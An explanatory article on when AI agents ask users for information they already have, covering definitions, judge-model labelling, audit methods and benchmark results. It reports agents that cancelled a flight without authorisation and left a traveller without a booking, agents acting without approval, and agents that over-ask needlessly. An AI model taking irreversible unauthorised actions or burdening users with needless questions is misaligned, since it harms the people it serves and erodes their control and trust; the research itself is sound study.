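# When AI agents ask for information they have already been given

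## What makes a question redundant

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or filling in web forms. Many agents can also ask questions of the person who set the task, and a question is redundant when it asks for something that person has already told the agent, as sometimes happens. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), who trained a model to ask about gaps in bug reports, give an example. A developer reports that the build (the step that turns source code into a working program) fails with an exit code (the number a process returns when it stops) of 1, and the model asks which exit code the build returns.

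Agents have good reason to ask for missing information, because people leave details out of their requests. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed information from bug reports, the share of cases their coding agent solved fell from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 reports. Asking for a missing detail can help the agent solve the problem, but asking again for an exit code it already has makes a person stop and answer without giving the agent anything new.

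### How an agent asks, and what it can read

Some agents ask in the chat, where the model ends its turn with a question and waits. Others have a question tool, a function that sends the model's question to the user and returns the reply so that the model can resume work. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave such a tool, named ask_user, to agents on three benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks).

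The model writes the question from its context, which is everything it can read at that moment. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the task text, the earlier turns of the conversation, the results of tool calls and the contents of any file the agent has opened. If the agent has only seen a file's name in a folder listing, the context contains the name but not the file's contents.

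In both studies, a simulated user answers the agent's questions. It is a language model that has the complete task, including the details the researchers removed from the agent's copy. Pu and colleagues allow theirs to provide only the removed details and have it tell the agent to use its best judgement about anything else. This keeps the experiment controlled, but it also means that a redundant question has almost no consequence for the agent, and the simulated user has no other work to interrupt.

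### Redundant, answerable, unanswerable

Vijayvargiya and colleagues sort each question by comparing it with the shortened bug report that the model saw and the full original, which stands in for what the user knows. Suppose the original gave the build's exit code and the Python version, and the researchers deleted only the Python version. "Which exit code does the build return?" is redundant, because the shortened report contains the answer. "Which Python version?" is answerable, because the model lacks the answer and the user has it. "What is the internal execution order of the middleware stack?", another of their examples, is unanswerable, because neither text contains the answer and someone who only ran the program could not observe it.

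Their model asks before any work begins, when it has read only the report. An agent halfway through a job has read much more, so the definition has to cover its whole context. Let C be the agent's context and U be what the user knows. A question is redundant if C states the answer or the answer follows directly from C; it is answerable if C does not settle it but U does; it is unanswerable if neither does. C has to be checked first because the user knows the exit code too, so checking U alone would misclassify the redundant question as answerable.

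In practice, a judge model, a language model that labels or scores another model's output, assigns the labels. The full report is only a rough proxy for U, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge. A real reporter may know the Python version without having written it down, or may have pasted in a log without understanding it. This uncertainty makes it harder to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but it doesn't affect the redundant label, which depends only on text already in the model's context.

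### Where the fact is

Several kinds of avoidable question look alike to the person who receives them. They differ in where the fact is when the agent asks.

| Where the fact is | Example | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|
| In the context | The user wrote "exit code 1"; the agent asks for the exit code | Yes |
| In a file the agent could open but has not | The build log is in the project folder, unopened; the agent asks what the log shows | No |
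| Inferable with certainty | The agent has read that the build exited with code 1, and asks whether the build succeeded | Yes |
| Inferable only as a good guess | File paths in the log look like Linux; the agent asks which operating system the user runs | No |
| In an earlier turn, since cut or summarised away | The user gave the exit code two hours ago, and the summary dropped it | No |

The case most often confused with true redundancy is a question about a file the agent has not opened. Asking a person to read out a log that the agent could open in a second is poor behaviour, and it may irritate the person more than the exit-code question. But the agent has not overlooked anything it read, and the remedy is to make it look before asking. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) separates the two problems in its prompt for a question-asking model, with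 one line against asking for data that tools can retrieve and another against repeating earlier questions. The judge prompt of Pu and colleagues also has separate flags for facts already in the task prompt and facts the agent could have found by exploring.

Redundancy is harder to judge when the answer must be inferred, because an agent can guess nearly everything with some confidence. A workable rule is to call a question redundant only if the context settles the answer, rather than just making it likely. Pu and colleagues label a shortened task benign when agents reliably succeed at it despite the deletion. An agent that asks for the deleted detail in such a task could fairly be marked down for asking an avoidable question, but it had not been given that detail.

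A repeated question is redundant only if the answer is still in the text the model can read. That text is limited in length, so the software around a long-running agent drops old turns or replaces them with a summary. If this removes something the user already provided, such as an exit code, the agent may ask for it again. Counting that question as redundant would treat the software's deletion as the model's mistake, and training the model to read its context more carefully would not recover the missing text. If the summary kept the exit code, the question is redundant.

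A single question can also be only partly redundant. "Which Python version are you on, and what exit code do you get?" is half answerable and half redundant, and one label for the whole question hides the redundant half. Bundling several questions into one was the most common flaw that Pu and colleagues found in agents' questions.

### Asking about a stated fact with good reason

Sometimes an agent should ask about something its context already mentions, for example when sources conflict. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, describes a task in which the user wants a briefing written from the approved 2024 version of a policy document. The file's metadata gives the version as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025, so the context contains two different answers to the question of which version is approved.

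A stated value may also be out of date. If the user gave a Python version last week and has since mentioned an upgrade, the agent can no longer rely on that number for the version the machine runs today.

Speech also makes it harder to judge whether a question is redundant. Many voice agents use a transcription program to turn the caller's words into text for the language model, and *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) notes that such systems often mishear names and confirmation codes. One wrong character makes a code useless but barely changes a standard word-error score. Because the code in the model's context may not be the one the caller spoke, it is sensible for the agent to read it back. Asking for it from scratch a third time is harder to justify, and the benchmark marks agents down for repeating themselves and for losing track of earlier turns.

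The last good reason to ask is that an action cannot be undone. Liu and colleagues observed agents that had been told to cancel a flight and rebook with a window seat. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and left the traveller without a booking. A confirmation request before the cancellation would repeat facts the agent already has, such as the flight and the date, but it would ask for permission to go ahead under the circumstances the agent has just discovered, and the context does not contain that permission. People seem to care about permission even when things turn out well. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, found that some participants rated an action as successful but still regretted that the agent had taken it without authorisation.

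These exceptions all fit the definition, because in each one the context contains something that resembles the answer the agent needs but not the answer itself. The agent can make this clear in how it words the question. "The file says 2024 and the registry says 2025; which should I use?" shows the user that the agent has done its reading, whereas "Which version should I use?" looks careless even when the agent has good reason to ask. A request for permission can also be redundant. If the user has said "book it without checking with me", then "Shall I book it?" asks for permission the user has already given.

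### What needless questions cost

Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks of asking questions during long tasks: it interrupts the person, delays the work, and reduces trust when questions pile up. They do not measure the size of these effects. Studies with real people give some idea, though none isolates redundant questions.

The closest evidence comes from web search. For *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues had 89 people carry out search tasks, with or without questions from the search system. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.65 in sessions that showed only high-quality questions, 3.33 in sessions with no questions and 3.00 in sessions that showed only low-quality ones. Low-quality questions were useless or off-topic, such as asking someone who is planning a trip to Bellevue, Washington what they want to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Ratings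 varied a good deal from person to person, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but the ordering is plausible and agrees with an earlier, larger study. That study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), found that even middling questions did harm and that users may be better off with none. A redundant question is on topic but useless, and the uselessness probably matters more.

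In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), shoppers answered between 11 and 21 questions on average to find a product, though some gave up from fatigue or because the questions were irrelevant. Between 12% and 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for. This suggests that when an agent asks again for a fact it already has, the user may answer incorrectly, and the agent may then have two conflicting values instead of one correct one.

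The best available figure on trust combines the effect of needless questions with that of acting without approval. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, showed 30 people logs of an agent at work over a simulated week and asked them to rate it as if they were its user. Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after the agent departed from the user's stated wishes about when to check first, and recovered by only 1.27 points when the agent returned to good behaviour. The logs included both an agent that kept asking although the user had delegated the job and one that acted without the approval the user had demanded. Acting without approval may well account for most of the drop.

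Relevant questions can make users less careful, even though they don't annoy them. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, which asked half of them two questions chosen for their relevance. Those who got the questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also checked the assistant's answers less carefully and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged.

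### The opposite error

Agents can also fail by guessing instead of asking, and several benchmarks find this more common than asking redundant questions. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites while receiving images from the user's point of view. Its reviewers examined 78 successful runs on tasks designed to call for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent picked an item while the request still had at least two possible readings, and it received a clarifying answer first in only 3, so most of the successes were lucky. Pu and colleagues tested five models and found that GPT-5.2 tended to ask too much and the other four too little. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on their software tasks, although it was told that critical information might be missing.

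These benchmarks skew the result because their designers make requests unclear on purpose, which gives agents many chances to guess without asking and fewer to ask a redundant question. Liu and colleagues correct for this by pairing each task that calls for restraint with a nearly identical one that the agent should carry out. An agent that always stops to ask scores zero, as does one that never stops. The best of 17 models handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

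Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, so telling an agent to ask less is a crude remedy. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions instead of 186 across the same set of trials. Its gain from asking also fell, from 23.3 points to 16.7 on a measure of partial progress, so some of the questions it dropped had been worth asking.

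Developers would rather train a model to tell the cases apart, and they have two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example outputs, here good questions about bug reports. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own questions, each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward can come from the final result, such as whether the agent fixed the bug, or from a judge model that rates the questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples, then reinforcement learning on 1,000 further cases. A judge model supplied the reward because running the coding agent to completion for every set of questions would have taken too much computing power.

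## Checking a question against the context

Anyone with a log of an agent's work can label the agent's questions in five steps, and a judge model can do the same for large numbers of questions.

1. Save the exact text that the model received when it wrote the question. The chat window is a poor substitute, because it may show turns that the model could no longer read. Leave out everything that arrived afterwards, including the user's reply.
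2. Split the question into parts that the user could answer separately.
3. For each part, look for the answer in the saved text.
4. For each part, look for the answer in what the user knows, which in an experiment means the full version of the task.
5. Assign the label from the two results.

| Answer in the context? | Answer in the full task? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Redundant |
| No | Yes | Answerable |
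| No | No | Unanswerable |
| Yes | No | Redundant, but inspect the two texts |

The last row should be empty, because researchers make the agent's copy by removing details from the full task. But a language model often does the rewriting, and it can add things. In an example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 shortened a request for a change to Astropy, a code library for astronomers, but added a remark about type checks and three new questions at the end. The researchers inspected 50 such rewrites by hand to see whether the right details had been removed and the rest kept, but none of their labels covers a question that only the shortened text answers.

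The first step, establishing what text the agent "saw", is harder for some agents than for others. Bogavelli and colleagues test voice agents, some of which use a transcription program to feed a language model. They judge those agents against the transcript, including its errors. Other models take in the audio directly, and the team judges them against the words the simulated caller was meant to speak. The team also has to merge three separate logs to rebuild each conversation, and sometimes an event is missing or one turn appears as two, which can make the label wrong.

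It is best to set a rule for splitting a question into parts before labelling starts, because finer splitting produces more parts and so changes the percentages calculated from them.

The fourth step is necessary even when the user has replied, because the reply alone may not show which label is right. On one of their benchmarks, Pu and colleagues tell the simulated user to answer the parts of a bundled question that it can and to say it is unsure about the rest. That user supplies only the removed details, so it can reply "I'm not sure" to both a redundant part and an unanswerable one. Only a comparison with the two texts can distinguish these parts.

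### One prompt or two passes

Vijayvargiya and colleagues built the check twice, once for analysing and evaluating questions and once for the training reward.

The evaluation version is a single prompt to GPT-5 containing the shortened bug report, the original report and a numbered list of questions. For each question, GPT-5 returns one true-or-false value for whether the original contains the answer and another for whether the shortened report does. Together, the two values determine the label, as in the table above. The researchers applied these labels to questions that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano wrote for 500 shortened reports.

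This check takes little compute, but the judge doesn't output the answer its verdict relies on, so anyone who doubts a "true" has to search the report for it. The judge is also given both texts and could credit the shortened report with a detail that only the original contains. GPT-5, which acts as the judge, also shortened the reports, wrote some of the questions and played the simulated user in the same study. If it misreads a passage in one role, it may well misread it in another.

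The training version of the judge uses Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba, and works in two passes. In the first, it receives only the shortened report and must answer each question from it or write "I don't know". In the second, it reviews the questions it answered and decides whether each was redundant or still required information the report lacked.

The second pass keeps questions that the context only partly answers from being marked redundant. Suppose a report gives the Python version as 3.9 and the model asks for the versions of Python and Sphinx. The first pass produces "Python 3.9", and a rule that treated every answered question as redundant would penalize the model for asking about Sphinx. Splitting the question beforehand handles this case better because each part gets its own label, while the second pass must choose one label for the whole question. Splitting does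 not resolve every partial answer. If the report mentions "a recent Python" and the model asks for the exact version, the question has only one part, and someone still has to judge whether the vague answer is good enough.

The first pass also leaves a written answer. If the judge writes "Python 3.11" and the report has 3.9, the mistake is obvious. The training version loses some of this benefit when it turns to the original report. The judge still answers each question in writing, but the final output is a count of answerable questions with a brief explanation. That is enough for a training score, but an audit needs a label for every part.

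Both versions have a rule for generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" The GPT-5 prompt requires the judge to mark them false for both texts, which makes them unanswerable. Qwen3-32B can reply "Generic question" when it checks the original report, which also makes the question unanswerable. The unanswerable label therefore covers both questions whose answers the user doesn't know and questions that any user could answer but that ask for nothing specific.

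The rule may also cause a judge to miss some redundant questions. If a report fully describes a failure and the agent asks "Could you describe the problem?", the context already answers this generic question, but a judge that follows the GPT-5 prompt could label it unanswerable. It would be safer to give generic questions their own label and apply it only after checking whether the context answers the question.

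### The sphinx-10435 example

Sphinx is a program that turns plain text files into documentation, and sphinx-10435 is a report of unwanted spaces in the PDFs it produces. According to Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the shortened version of the report describes the spaces but omits the error context, the steps to reproduce the fault and details of the user's software. Three models, including CLARITI, the small model the researchers trained, wrote 11 questions about it. Several questions mention a "role", which is markup that tells Sphinx to treat some text as, for instance, Python code.

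| Model | Question, condensed | Printed label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | Which versions of Sphinx, Python, Pygments and the LaTeX tools? Any custom settings or role? | Answerable |
| GPT-5 Nano | Can you give a minimal snippet that shows the fault? Do the spaces appear without surrounding text? | Redundant |
| GPT-5 Nano | How exactly do you build the PDF? Any custom scripts? | Answerable |
| GPT-5 Nano | Does it affect other roles and languages? Does the HTML output have the spaces? | Unanswerable |
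| GPT-5 | Which software versions, operating system and build command? | Answerable |
| GPT-5 | How did you define the role? Can you share the configuration file and a snippet? | Answerable |
| GPT-5 | Can you share a minimal project and the LaTeX file it generates? Are the spaces explicit in that file? | Unanswerable |
| GPT-5 | When did this start, and which versions did not have the fault? | Answerable |
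| CLARITI | Can you share screenshots of correct and incorrect output? | Answerable |
| CLARITI | Can you give a reproducible example with the Python role? | Answerable |
| CLARITI | Which software versions? | Answerable |

The only question labeled redundant has two parts. The first asks for a snippet, which the shortened report may well contain. If so, the label is correct for that part. The second asks whether the spaces also appear without surrounding text, which a report could leave out even if it included a snippet. If this report omits that detail, the second part is a reasonable question that should be labeled either answerable or unanswerable, and the single printed label hides this.

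Even the label for the first part is doubtful. CLARITI's request for a reproducible example is much the same as GPT-5 Nano's request for a snippet, yet the first is labelled answerable and the second redundant. GPT-5 asks for similar material twice, with one request labelled answerable and the other unanswerable, so four overlapping requests carry three different labels. The unanswerable label is understandable, because that question also asks about the inside of a LaTeX file, which few people reporting a bug would have examined. There is no such clear difference between the requests for a snippet and a reproducible example. The researchers write in their summary that the report lacks steps to reproduce the fault, which fits CLARITI's label better than GPT-5 Nano's. The table abridges the questions and omits the shortened report, so a reader cannot check which label is right.

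A report about the plotting library Matplotlib raises a similar doubt. GPT-5 Nano asks whether the fault persists when numbers or dates replace the text labels on the horizontal axis, and the judge calls this redundant. GPT-5 asks nearly the same question, but the researchers describe all of its questions on that report as unanswerable. The two labels cannot both be right, because a redundant question is answered in the shortened report and an unanswerable one is answered in neither text. The researchers also describe all three of GPT-5 Nano's questions on the report as redundant, although their table marks one as unanswerable.

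The researchers chose these few examples to illustrate other points, so they don't establish an error rate. But they suggest that a small change in wording can change a label.

### Overlapping flags

Pu and colleagues use the word "redundant" differently from the table of labels above. Their judge reads a whole run of the agent and answers yes, no or not applicable to 21 flags. The flag for redundant questions is defined as asking the same or a very similar question more than once. The flag for unnecessary questions covers asking for something that the task prompt still contains, which is closer to the table's sense of "redundant".

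The unnecessary and redundant flags overlap. An agent is flagged as redundant if it repeats a question or asks about information already provided, which includes facts in the prompt. The redundant flag applies only to agents that asked several questions. If an agent's only question is about an exit code that the prompt contains, the unnecessary flag is a yes and the redundant flag is not applicable. If the agent also asks a sensible second question, the request for the exit code can set off both flags, so adding the two together will count some questions twice.

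The unnecessary flag is the better of the two for counting requests for facts the agent already has, but it covers only the task prompt. If an agent opens a build log and then asks what the log contains, the answer is in its context but not in the prompt. The judge might treat the log as information already provided, or it might raise neither flag.

Pu and colleagues classify some questions about information already in the prompt as badly aimed, while their redundant and unnecessary flags belong to the category for asking too much. When they prepare a task, a model scores each removable detail for how easily an agent could recover it. The top score covers obvious details, including those the prompt states elsewhere. The researchers instruct the rewriting model to delete every occurrence of a removed detail, but if one survives and the agent asks for it, the flag for inferable information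 applies, which belongs to the badly aimed category.

The flags also apply to whole runs, so an agent that asks for one known fact gets the same flag as an agent that asks for ten. The category for asking too much has a third flag, for agents whose questions bring little improvement relative to how many they ask. The category's published rates are therefore an imperfect measure of how often agents ask for known facts.

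### When a voice agent asks again

Bogavelli and colleagues treat re-asking as one form of information loss, along with ignoring a constraint the caller has stated and failing to use a value returned by a tool. Their clearest example is an agent that asks for a confirmation number after the caller has given it and the agent has used it successfully. Asking for identification at the start of a call is not a fault.

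The judge excuses a repeated request if the transcript shows that speech recognition failed, for example, if the text is garbled or a code is missing characters. Without such evidence, the repeat counts against the agent. The agent can read a code back for confirmation without such evidence, because different sounds can be transcribed as the same text, so a transcript that looks right may still be wrong.

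The exception suits agents that work from a transcript, where mishearings are visible. It may be too strict for models that take in audio directly, because the judge sees the caller's intended words, which don't show what the model misheard. An agent that misheard a code and properly asked for it again could appear to have forgotten it.

The instructions require a distinction that the judge cannot make from a transcript. If an agent asks "What would you like to do?" after the caller has explained their goal, the judge should record information loss if the agent forgot the goal, and a badly formed question if the agent remembered it but worded the question vaguely.

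More usefully, the judge must support every decision, even a finding of no fault, with a sentence or two about specific parts of the transcript. It then rates the conversation from 1 to 3. A single minor lapse gives a 2, which still passes. Across 12 voice systems, 38.8% of conversations had no fault, 42.4% had minor ones and 18.8% had clear ones. These ratings combine information loss with needless tool calls, repeated statements and poor questions, so they show only that the judge found re-asking in at most 61.2% of conversations. The true share is probably far lower.

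### Long files and earlier turns

The model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained took at most 1,024 tokens of input, roughly 750 words, which a judge can read at once. An agent several hours into a job may have hundreds of pages of logs, files and conversation in its context. None of the three studies reports how accurate its labels are at that length, so the method below is based on reasoning and would need testing.

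The judge needs a search step before it reads. For each part of a question, the search should look for the subject ("exit code", "return status") and for the form an answer would take, such as a number after those words. It then passes the best matches to the judge with the lines around them. To call the part redundant, the judge must quote the words that answer it and give their location, either a turn number or a file and line. A simple program can catch invented quotations by checking that the words occur in the saved text.

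A quotation can be accurate and still not answer the question. For example, an agent can't learn how today's build ended from "exit code 1" in the log of last week's build. The judge therefore has to decide separately whether the quotation answers the question. If the answer is inferred from the text rather than stated in it, the judge should also write out the inference, so that a reader can see whether the conclusion is certain or only likely.

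People sometimes correct or update what they said in earlier turns. After finding a match, the search should therefore continue up to the point where the agent asked its question, looking for later statements on the same subject. If the user gives a Python version and later mentions upgrading, a judge that sees only the first mention will quote it accurately but assign the wrong label.

A quotation can prove that a fact was in the context, but a failed search can't prove that it was absent, because the search may have missed it. This method is therefore likely to undercount redundant questions when the context is long. One remedy is to have a judge read the entire context, in overlapping sections, for each of a random sample of question parts where the search found nothing. Doing this for every question would be impractical, but a sample is enough to estimate how many answers the search misses.

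### Auditing the judge

Vijayvargiya and colleagues do not report how often their judge agrees with people, and they acknowledge that it may diverge from human judgement. Pu and colleagues do not report any human check of their flags either. Bogavelli and colleagues provide the best evidence, but it concerns their whole rating of how well a conversation moves forward, and re-asking is a small part of that rating.

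The researchers first compared three candidate judges on 136 conversations. GPT-5.2 matched the reference label in 78.7% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 in 74.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 69.1%, so even the best judge disagreed with the reference about one time in five. When all three models agreed on a rating, it became the reference label without human review, so a mistake they all made would have gone unnoticed.

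For the final test, two linguists labelled 63 new conversations. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.845 between the judge and the linguists and 0.769 between the two linguists. On the simpler question of whether a conversation passed, kappa was lower, at 0.664 and 0.553 respectively. The 0.664 is uncertain because there were so few conversations, and its 95% interval is 0.492 to 0.805.

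The judge agreed with the linguists more than they agreed with each other, but the linguists could read the candidate judges' verdicts and reasoning, without the models' names, while they worked. This probably pulled the human labels towards the judge's, although the researchers allowed it because people struggled to find subtle faults in long transcripts unaided. It would be fairer to show labellers the passages that the search retrieved and withhold the verdict until they have committed to a label.

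The judge's scores also vary when it rates the same conversation more than once. Bogavelli and colleagues ran it three times on the same conversations from four voice systems, and differences between runs accounted for 23% to 37% of the variation in scores. An easy precaution is to run the judge several times and have a person review the cases where its results differ.

Overall accuracy is a poor target for an audit of redundancy labels, because redundant questions may be rare. If one question in 20 is redundant, a judge that never uses the label is right 95% of the time. It is more informative to draw one sample from the questions that the judge called redundant and another from the rest, and to have people label both. Let q be the share of all questions that the judge calls redundant, p the share of those that people confirm, and m the share of the remaining questions that people find redundant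 after all. The corrected rate is

r = qp + (1 − q)m.

Suppose the judge labels 100 of 1,000 questions redundant. People confirm 80% of those and find that 2% of the other 900 are also redundant. The corrected rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.098, which is close to the judge's 10% only because the 20 false alarms nearly cancel the 18 misses. The judge's rate would be accurate enough to publish, but training on its labels would penalize 20 legitimate questions and fail to penalize 18 redundant ones.

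Planted answers can test a judge without much labelling. The evaluator takes a question that people agree is answerable, inserts the answer into the agent's context and runs the check again. The label should change to redundant, then change back when the answer is removed. Moving the answer from the start of the context to the middle of a long log shows whether the judge misses facts in certain places. Rewording the question without changing its meaning should not change the label. In the Matplotlib example, this rewording test would probably have exposed the conflict between the two labels.

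## Measuring how often an agent does it

Once the questions in a log are labeled, the choice of denominator for the rate of redundant questions can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose agent A runs 100 tasks and asks one question in each of 10 tasks, and 5 of those questions are redundant. Agent B asks three questions in each of its 100 tasks, and 30 of the 300 are redundant, each in a different task. A has the higher share of redundant questions, at 50% compared with 10% for B, but B asks a redundant question in 30% of its tasks, compared with 5% for A.

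Four benchmarks from 2026 let agents or chat models ask questions, but none reports either figure separately. They count redundant questions together with other wasted ones, or measure something related.

### A test set in pairs

The basic test uses a set of tasks, each in two versions, one complete and one with a necessary detail removed. The complete versions are essential because an agent tested only on incomplete tasks always has a reason to ask.

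The complete version of a task must actually contain all the information an agent needs. Pu and colleagues checked this by having agents attempt the original tasks first. They kept tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of external tools, only if each of three reference models solved them at least once in three attempts. TheAgentCompany, a simulated office, was too hard for that rule, because only 7 of its 33 candidate tasks were ever fully solved. They instead kept 13 of its tasks on which the models passed at least half of the intermediate checkpoints on average. This is weaker evidence that the tasks were complete, since unnoticed gaps in the original text could have caused some of the failures.

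The incomplete version of each task also needs to be checked. Pu and colleagues used a language model to delete one or two details from each prompt, then had agents attempt the shortened tasks with no one to ask. They counted the missing information as critical if the agents never succeeded. But a deletion can also produce a different task that is still complete. For example, removing the age limits from a request for all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request for all users, which an agent can carry out without asking a question. The researchers discarded 18 of the 233 shortened tasks from TheAgentCompany for this reason.

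Deletion can also leave a sentence so odd that an agent might ask what it means without having overlooked anything. In one spreadsheet task, an instruction to centre the values became "Make sure all cell values are in their cells".

The agent then gets a question tool, which it doesn't have to use, and a simulated user who has the complete text. The instructions about the tool matter a good deal. Pu and colleagues warned their agents about missing information and told them that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. Both remarks encourage the agent to ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of removing a similar reminder. On puzzles about gene regulation, the share of runs in which Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, gathered enough information fell by 13.7 percentage points. For GPT-5-mini the drop was 2.3 points, which is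 within the noise. In a test for redundancy, the neutral choice is to tell the agent that the tool exists without saying whether it will need it.

### The measures

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Redundant questions per question | redundant questions ÷ all questions |
| Trials with a redundant question | trials with at least one redundant question ÷ all trials |
| Clear-query asking rate | trials on complete tasks in which the agent asks anything ÷ all trials on complete tasks |
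| Question precision | questions that target missing information ÷ all questions |
| Repeated-query rate | questions that an earlier reply already answered ÷ all questions after the first reply |

"Question" here means a part that the user could answer separately, as in the labelling steps above.

The clear-query asking rate is the easiest of these measures to compute, because the evaluator only has to check whether the agent called the tool and doesn't need a judge. It gives an upper bound on how often an agent asks for information it has already been given, since an agent can also respond to a complete request by asking about unnecessary details that the request doesn't mention. It also counts each request only once, whether the agent asks one question or ten.

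Question precision also puts an upper limit on the share of questions that are redundant. Questions that don't count toward precision are redundant, unanswerable or irrelevant, so an agent with 60% precision can have at most 40% redundant questions. Precision is always zero on complete tasks because nothing is missing, so an average over complete and incomplete versions depends on how many of each the test contains. It makes sense to report precision for incomplete tasks only.

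A repeated question counts toward the last measure only if the earlier reply answered it. If the user said "I'm not sure", asking again in different words may be tiresome, but the answer still isn't in the context.

### Over-clarification in five models

Pu and colleagues produced 285 shortened tasks, 100 each from SWE-Bench Pro and MCP-Atlas and 85 from TheAgentCompany. The missing detail was critical in 121 tasks and benign in 70. In the other 94, agents sometimes succeeded without it. The researchers gave five models three attempts at each task, but Claude Opus 4.5 has no results on SWE-Bench Pro.

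How often a model asked depended heavily on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the tool in 79% of trials in the simulated office, 73% on MCP-Atlas and 11% on software repairs, but GPT-5.2 stayed above 80% on every benchmark. A model's asking rate therefore means little unless the tasks are named.

A judge model then looked for faults in trials where the agent had asked something. The table gives the share of those trials with a fault in the over-clarification category, along with the asking rate on MCP-Atlas.

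| Model | Trials judged | Over-clarification | Over-clarification, failed trials only | Asked at all, MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 280 | 38% | 46% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 167 | 22% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 188 | 15% | 30% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153 | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 132 | 8% | 16% | 50% |

The 38% is the share of GPT-5.2's trials that raised at least one of the category's three flags (repetition, facts already in the prompt, poor return on the questions), not the share of its questions that were redundant. It is better read as a rough upper limit on the share of trials with a redundant question, though the true share could be higher because the flags can miss questions about opened files.

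For some models, the number of questions gives a rough idea of how much over-clarification involved asking for facts already in the prompt. The flag for repetition requires more than one question, and the flag for poor return requires at least three, so a single question fits only the flag for facts already in the prompt. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 called the tool an average of 1.11 times in trials where it called it at all, so at most 11% of those trials included a second call. The judge found over-clarification in 22% of Sonnet's trials. If the judged trials resemble those on MCP-Atlas, at least half of the flagged ones had a single call and so fit only the flag for stated facts. This inference fails if the judge counted the parts of a bundled question separately, which it may well have done because bundling was common. Still, the figures suggest that requests for stated facts make up a meaningful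 share of Sonnet's 22%. The same argument does not work for GPT-5.2, which asked more often per trial.

The over-clarification rate also makes models that ask often look better by comparison, because it leaves out trials without questions. GPT-5.2's rate is just under five times Gemini 3 Flash's, but Flash asked nothing in half of its MCP-Atlas trials. Multiplying each model's rate by the share of its trials with questions gives over-clarification in about 37% of all trials for GPT-5.2 and 4% for Flash, a ninefold difference. This is only an estimate, because the judged trials are a subset of those with questions (on MCP-Atlas alone, GPT-5.2 asked in about 291 trials).

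Over-clarification was more common when the task failed, partly because a failed trial shows little improvement and so triggers the flag for poor return more easily. The higher rate therefore doesn't by itself show that needless questions do damage. The samples are also small. With 132 trials, Flash's 8% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 14%, and the difference between 12% for Gemini 3 Pro and 15% for Opus 4.5 could easily be chance. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the rest is too large to be chance.

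Pu and colleagues report asking rates only for the shortened tasks, so the closest available substitute for a clear-query asking rate is the rate on benign tasks. In a comparison of prompting methods on TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 with the standard set-up asked in 74% of trials when the missing detail was critical and in 58% when the task was benign. With a method that makes the agent write a plan first, it asked in 77% of critical trials and 88% of benign ones, so it no longer asked more often when the missing detail was critical. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because the comparison included only 15 benign tasks and its overall asking rate for the standard set-up was 73%, against 87% for the same model and benchmark in the main results.

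### Question precision and Ask-F1

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured question precision directly in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* Their benchmark has 300 tasks, half software repairs and half requests for a database query. Human annotators built three to five gaps, which the researchers call blockers, into each task. In 42% of blockers a necessary value is missing, in 36% the request has several possible readings, and in 22% two instructions conflict.

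An agent usually has to start work before it can notice a blocker. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it had tools for exploring the database, but only 11% when it could just read the requests. This makes the benchmark closer to real agent work than one whose gaps are all visible at the start. By the time the agent asks a question, its context contains more information that it could overlook.

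The agent's questions go to another model, Llama 3.3 70B, which compares each with the list of blockers. If the question targets one, the model returns the answer. Otherwise it returns the fixed words "irrelevant question". For an agent that asks the questions Q about the blockers B, the scores are

precision = relevant questions ÷ |Q|

recall = blockers resolved ÷ |B|

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

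Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. In the researchers' example, an agent facing five blockers asks 50 questions and resolves four of the blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

| Model | Database: precision | Recall | Questions per task | Software: precision | Recall | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
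| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55% | 14% | 1.0 | 57% | 24% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 23% | 1.7 | 52% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 59% | 6.6 | 48% | 36% | 2.7 |
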